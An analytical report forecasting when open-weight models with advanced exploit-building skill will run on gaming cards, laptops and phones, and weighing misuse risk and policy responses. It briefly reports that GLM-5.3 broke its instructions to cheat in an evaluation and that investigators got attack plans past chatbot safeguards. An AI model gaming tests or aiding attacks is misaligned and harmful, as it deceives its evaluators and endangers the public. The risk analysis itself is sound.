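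Citizen Hacker, a website with a countdown, estimates when a downloadable model of any size will match Mythos Preview. It does this by extrapolating from the record scores of open-weight models, though it has only five or six for each test. To match Mythos Preview, a model must score 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, 77.8% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro and 83.1% on CyberGym, so the countdown uses the latest of the three projected dates. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 passed the CyberGym threshold with 84.5%, but gave no scores for it on the other two tests. The project calls all open-weight models locally runnable, so its countdown doesn't show how fast models are shrinking.

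Questions on forecasting platforms have covered open models in general rather than particular devices. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), a Metaculus question covering several years, drew forecasts from 126 people. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, but Metaculus annulled the part for 2026, so nobody can score those forecasts. Traders in the prediction market *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* pointed out that the gap would close almost automatically once both kinds of model neared the maximum score.

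### Criteria for scoring the forecast

A forecast can only fail if its wording fixes the device, the test and the judge in advance. These criteria would settle when a model with GLM-5.3's exploit-building skill fits on a gaming card:

1. **Model.** Anyone can download the weights without the developer's approval. Versions that other people have trained further or compressed also count.
2. **Device.** The model runs on one RTX 5090 with 32 GB, or on another consumer card that costs no more than $2,500 in 2026 dollars. The weights and context stay in the card's memory, and no other computer runs a language model for it.
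3. **Score.** The compressed copy that runs on the card builds complete exploits in at least 41 of 410 attempts on the 2026 version of ExploitBench, with ten attempts at each of its 41 tasks.
4. **Time.** Each attempt ends after 300 exchanges with the test environment or six hours on the card, whichever comes first.
5. **Conduct.** Testers disable web access, keep full records and reject any success in which the model recalled a published exploit or broke the rules of the test.
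6. **Judge.** CAISI, AISI or an independent laboratory that publishes its records carries out the test. A developer's own score is not enough.
7. **Date.** The crossing date is the day the weights became public, provided that a judge confirms the score within six months. If no judge has tested a suitable model by then, the question remains unscored rather than resolving as "no".

The cutoff is set at 41, below GLM-5.3's 50 successes, to allow for chance. A cutoff of 50 would fail an equally capable model almost half the time. If the attempts are independent, a cutoff of 41 would pass such a model about 92% of the time, and would pass a model with a true success rate of 8% about 8% of the time.

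The criteria count only complete exploits because scoring rules differ widely. Z.ai's model card gives GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, but that score includes partial credit and combines the best results from three versions of each task. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and got 12%. The software around the model also affects the score. According to noze, Z.ai ran its tests inside Anthropic's Claude Code program with reasoning effort set to maximum. Judges should therefore state which program they used and allow equally capable ones.

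A time limit is necessary because a home device can be too slow for a test designed for data centers. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its narrow cybersecurity tasks. Generating all of them would take almost five hours on a card that produces 151 tokens per second. On a phone that produces 11 tokens per second, it would take 63 hours and 37 full battery charges. At six hours each, 410 attempts could take more than 100 days on one card, so judges may run several identical cards in parallel.

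The rule on conduct is needed because GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in one of Irregular's evaluations, as Pogorelec also reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Judges could also add a second test using bugs that became public only after the model's release, though its difficulty would be harder to compare with the first test's.

CAISI is a plausible judge because it already uses ExploitBench. Its counts of the milestones each model reaches would also give early warning.

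The same criteria work for laptops and phones if we replace the card with a 16 GB laptop under $1,200 or a phone with 12 GB, and allow 24 hours per attempt. Including a one-in-ten chance that nobody publishes a suitable model, the forecast in a form that can be scored is:

| Device | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming card | 45% | 75% | 90% |
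| Laptop with 16 GB | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Phone with 12 GB | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Microcontroller with 8 MB | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

These are probabilities that the model both fits and passes within the time limit, but the formula covers only whether it fits. They are therefore slightly high for phones, which may be too slow or get too hot to finish long attempts even when the weights fit.

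## Whether a model that runs locally can be used to do harm

A model with GLM-5.3's exploit-building skill will probably fit on a top gaming card within about two years, but that doesn't tell us how much harm will follow. To get from "runs locally" to "raises the risk", we have to assume four things:

1. The device runs the model fast enough to finish a harmful task.
2. The user could not get the same help as easily from a hosted model or a rented server.
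3. The user lacked this help and nothing else.
4. Defenders have not closed the opening in the meantime.

Each assumption fails in some important cases. Attackers who want to use an open model for cyberattacks can already rent one, so owning the hardware adds little. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials and laboratory skill, which no device supplies.

### Access and performance effects

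Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability spreads from the developers who reach it first. They write the performance p that a developer gets from spending i dollars on training as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year and more people can afford it, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect, so the developers with the most money tend to reach new capabilities first.

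If a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls threefold each year, it will cost about $1.2 million in four years, which many companies could pay. A developer who still spends $100 million at that point will get a model that would cost $8.1 billion to train today.

This theory covers the cost of training, which home users of an open-weight model don't pay. Pilz and colleagues note that publishing the weights spreads a capability immediately and irreversibly. But the cost of running a model follows a similar pattern to the cost of training. Over time, a 32 GB card can run models that once needed a server, while data center owners can run even better ones.

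Defenders have the time between a capability's first discovery and its spread to prepare. For exploit building, less than five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If the median forecast for a gaming card is right, such a card will be able to run a comparable model about 20 months after the announcement. That later date is a poor deadline for defenders, because anyone who can rent a server has had access to such a model since August 2026.

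Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their better models, and their ability to run many copies at once, to protect everyone else. This works fairly well for software, because a stronger model can find a flaw before a weaker one does, and a single fix protects every computer that installs it.

It works much less well where attack is easier than defense. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a model that predicts protein behavior might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Even if it did, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the cure. Defenders' lead also loses its value near a performance ceiling, where a better model is no more useful for the task. Attackers can then catch up completely, and the outcome depends on whether attack or defense is easier.

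Defenders may also be unable to use the better model freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warns, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers do.

### Rented and owned hardware

Attackers already use AI on a large scale and do not need better home computers to do so. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency attributes the attackers' low costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security teams originally built these to test their own defenses. Attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open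 models" or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers.

The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing doesn't show that the model caused it. The NCSC's explanation covers open models in general, the frameworks and the resellers. Open-weight models also don't have to be run locally, because many companies host them cheaply. The resellers are clearer evidence that home hardware isn't the constraint, since their customers get hosted models without passing the provider's account checks.

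The attacks were also less advanced than the exploit building that made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The tools did work faster, search more thoroughly and cost less to run. They were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. A forecast that tracks only the most advanced skill would therefore miss much of the current harm, which comes from automating ordinary attacks.

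Renting is cheap even for advanced work. GLM-5.3 Flash's attack on Chrome cost $20.40, so the launch price of an RTX 5090 would pay for almost 100 such runs. Few attackers with a credit card, their own or a stolen one, would need to wait until the model fits on that GPU.

Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram also told Juelich that the group began using AI years ago. The government investigation shows that safeguards failed, but not that the models gave much uplift. RAND's earlier trial of attack planning found that using a model had no significant effect.

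Running a model locally still avoids a form of control that applies to rented hardware. Pilz and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and shut down harmful models. They note that Amazon's cloud service dropped the social media site Parler after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. If governments made such checks effective and stopped the resellers, more attackers would have a reason to buy their own hardware. The limits of local hardware could then constrain attackers, which they mostly don't today.

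### The time cost of long tasks

A home device can be too slow for long tasks even if the model fits. The time a task takes is

time = tokens ÷ tokens per second

so a task that needs ten million tokens takes a million seconds at ten tokens per second, or about 11.6 days. The table applies this to speeds measured on home devices and to an assumed rented server that runs 20 sessions at 50 tokens per second each. The home devices run models of very different ability, so the table compares only their speed.

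| Hardware and model | Tokens per second | Time for ten million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, 748.5 billion parameters read from storage | 0.72 at best | 161 days |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, one-bit Bonsai 27B | 11 | 10.5 days |
| M4 Max laptop, gpt-oss-120b | 75 | 37 hours |
| RTX 5090, GLM-4.7-Flash | 151 | 18 hours |
| Rented server, 20 sessions at once (assumed) | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |

A server is faster mainly because it works on many sessions at once. It reads the weights from memory once and uses them to produce a token for each session, so the memory bottleneck matters less. A gaming card can do this too if it has room for each session's context, but its memory is usually nearly full.

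The advantage is smaller when a task can't be split up. An AI agent has to see the result of one test before it chooses the next, so a single chain of ten million tokens would still take 2.3 days at 50 tokens per second. Searching many programs for flaws and repeating the same attempt many times are both easy to split up.

The difference in cost is small. If the server costs $20 an hour, the 2.8 hours cost about $56. A home computer that draws 500 watts for 11.6 days uses about 139 kilowatt-hours, which costs $25 at 18 cents each. The rented server costs $31 more, finishes about 100 times sooner and doesn't require the user to buy a computer.

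How much the delay matters depends on the task. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in popular software can wait twelve days, though a defender may find it first. An attacker inside a company's network may have only hours before security staff notice. The delay hardly matters for biological work, because the laboratory steps take much longer than generating the text.

### What offline and embedded use adds

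When a model runs offline, no provider sees the questions users ask it. This matters more for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. A cyberattack has to reach the target's network, where defenders can detect it. Someone planning a biological attack could work for months without contacting a target, so a hosted provider's logs might be the first sign of the plan.

Malware could also include its own model. Most of the early documented malware that called a language model while running used a hosted one, so the provider could disable that function by closing an account. A provider could not disable a model that ran on the victim's computer. But the malware would have to copy gigabytes of weights onto that computer, or find a suitable model already there, and running the model would use enough memory and processing power for someone to notice. An attacker can usually avoid these problems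 by running the model elsewhere and sending instructions over the network.

Harmful uses of AI on embedded hardware don't have to involve a language model. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones with onboard image recognition, which can keep following a target after jamming cuts the radio link. These drones need only a small model for one narrow task, and such models already run on small chips. The very low odds that a model on an 8 MB microcontroller could build exploits therefore don't apply to narrow uses like this one.

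### Materials, laboratory skill and targets

People need more than a model to cause serious harm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, their rate of success and their severity. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses six parameters for bioterrorism risk, including the number of people with both the resources and the intent to attack, the chances of technical and operational success, and the likelihood that an attack grows into an epidemic.

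Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 2% chance of producing the weapon and a 20% chance of using it successfully. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.2%. A model that guarantees a workable plan doubles this to 0.4%. A model that instead raises the chance of production to 10% increases the total to 1%. So a model's effect depends on whether it helps with the step that people find hardest.

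History suggests that weapons of mass destruction are very hard to produce and deliver. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its 1995 sarin attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The national security analyst Bergen (2026) writes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that past warnings about such attacks contained much hype, but he thinks the future could be far worse.

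That worry is reasonable, because AI might help with the steps that stopped earlier groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that AI could help such groups work out why an experiment failed. Such advice could replace some tacit knowledge, but it would not supply materials or equipment, and laboratory trials have not yet shown that it lets novices succeed.

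A cyberattack has fewer physical requirements. The attacker needs a reachable target with an unfixed weakness, and a criminal also needs a way to collect the money. Millions of poorly protected computers meet the first requirement, so extra AI capability leads to real attacks more directly than in biology. This explains why the NCSC could see a rise within three months. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism in general will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

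### Defensive use and the case for open release

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities. AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly, but they relied on familiar weaknesses.

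Supporters of open release make several arguments:

- Small security teams and open-source developers can't always get access to restricted models, as Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3.
- An organization under attack can examine its own confidential data with a local model, without sending the data to another company.
- Outside researchers can study a published model more thoroughly than a hosted one.
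- Attackers can already misuse hosted models, so publishing weights may add little risk. The lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 gives this view some support.

These arguments are fairly persuasive for models that add little to what attackers can already get, but weaker for the first model to reach a dangerous level. Defenders need time to install fixes, and immediate publication gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders. According to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

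Developers have options between full publication and secrecy. Pilz and colleagues recommend structured access, in which a developer gives the weights only to responsible researchers. This allows outside study, though it doesn't help a small company that wants to run the model itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explores ways to keep "the possibility of safe openness" for later models, which may be more capable and harder to govern. A developer could also publish after a delay, once defenders have used the model to fix the flaws it can find. A delay would achieve much less in biology, where no software update can protect people.

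### The Belfer Center's prediction about open models

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which makes nine predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI help might happen. In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Stephen Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. He predicted that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

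This prediction is about the kind of model attackers would use, not the date or likelihood of an attack. It is also quite broad, and would fail mainly if the attackers got past good safeguards, stole a closed model's weights or used a specialized scientific tool. Even if they used an open-weight model, they might have run it on a rented server rather than at home, so the prediction supports concern about published weights more than about home hardware.

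### Which policies still work

Some policies control the model or the computers that run it. Others control what an attacker still needs after using the model, and these keep working when the model runs on a home computer.

| Policy | What it controls | Effect once people can run the model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Release controls | Which weights become public | None on published models, but can delay stronger ones |
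| Filtering training data | What a model knows | Partly lasts, because the missing knowledge is also missing from the copy |
| Oversight of data centers | Large training runs and rented servers | None on home use, but still limits attacks on a large scale |
| Screening DNA orders | Access to genetic material | Unchanged |
| Faster patching | How long a flaw stays open | Unchanged |

**Release controls** have to take effect before a model is published, and they have to cover every developer with a comparable model. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined how Beijing might respond to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Three contributors put the chance of a release with little government intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%. GLM-5.3's release about six weeks later, after a two-week delay for safety work, came close to that scenario. In another of the article's scenarios, Washington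 decides that a ban would be pointless because people can share the model file directly with one another. A ban could still stop reputable companies from hosting the model, which would make it harder to rent but would not affect copies on people's own computers.

Data filtering lasts better because it changes the weights, although a user can still supply the missing information. It works better for obscure biological facts than for hacking skill, which overlaps with ordinary programming. It also works only if every developer of strong open models does it.

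Hardware controls are practical for data centers because a few companies own much of the world's AI computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues argue that oversight of large clusters can reveal the most capable models while they are in training, and can stop someone from running thousands of copies. Controls are less practical for gaming cards, laptops and phones because hundreds of millions of people buy them for ordinary purposes, and a limit on memory would have to tighten every time models shrank.

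**Screening DNA orders** means companies check customers and the genetic sequences they request before making synthetic DNA. The check works the same way whether a customer got advice from a hosted model, a local one or a textbook. Pilz and colleagues recommend screening together with controls on laboratory equipment. Its value depends on how many suppliers take part, because a customer refused by one company can try another. It also doesn't cover dangerous materials that people obtain in other ways.

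**Faster patching** works against any attacker who uses a known flaw. If building an exploit takes 11.6 days on a home device, a company that installs the fix within a week is safe from it, but if the attacker rents a server that needs less than three hours, the company has to patch the same day. In December, after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, the NCSC advised organizations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

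Many organizations can't patch that quickly, because they have to test a fix before installing it on equipment that must keep running. Cheap connected appliances are even harder to protect, because their makers often stop issuing updates while the appliances are still in use. For the next few years, the small chips in these appliances are much more likely to be targets of AI-assisted attacks than to run the models used in those attacks.
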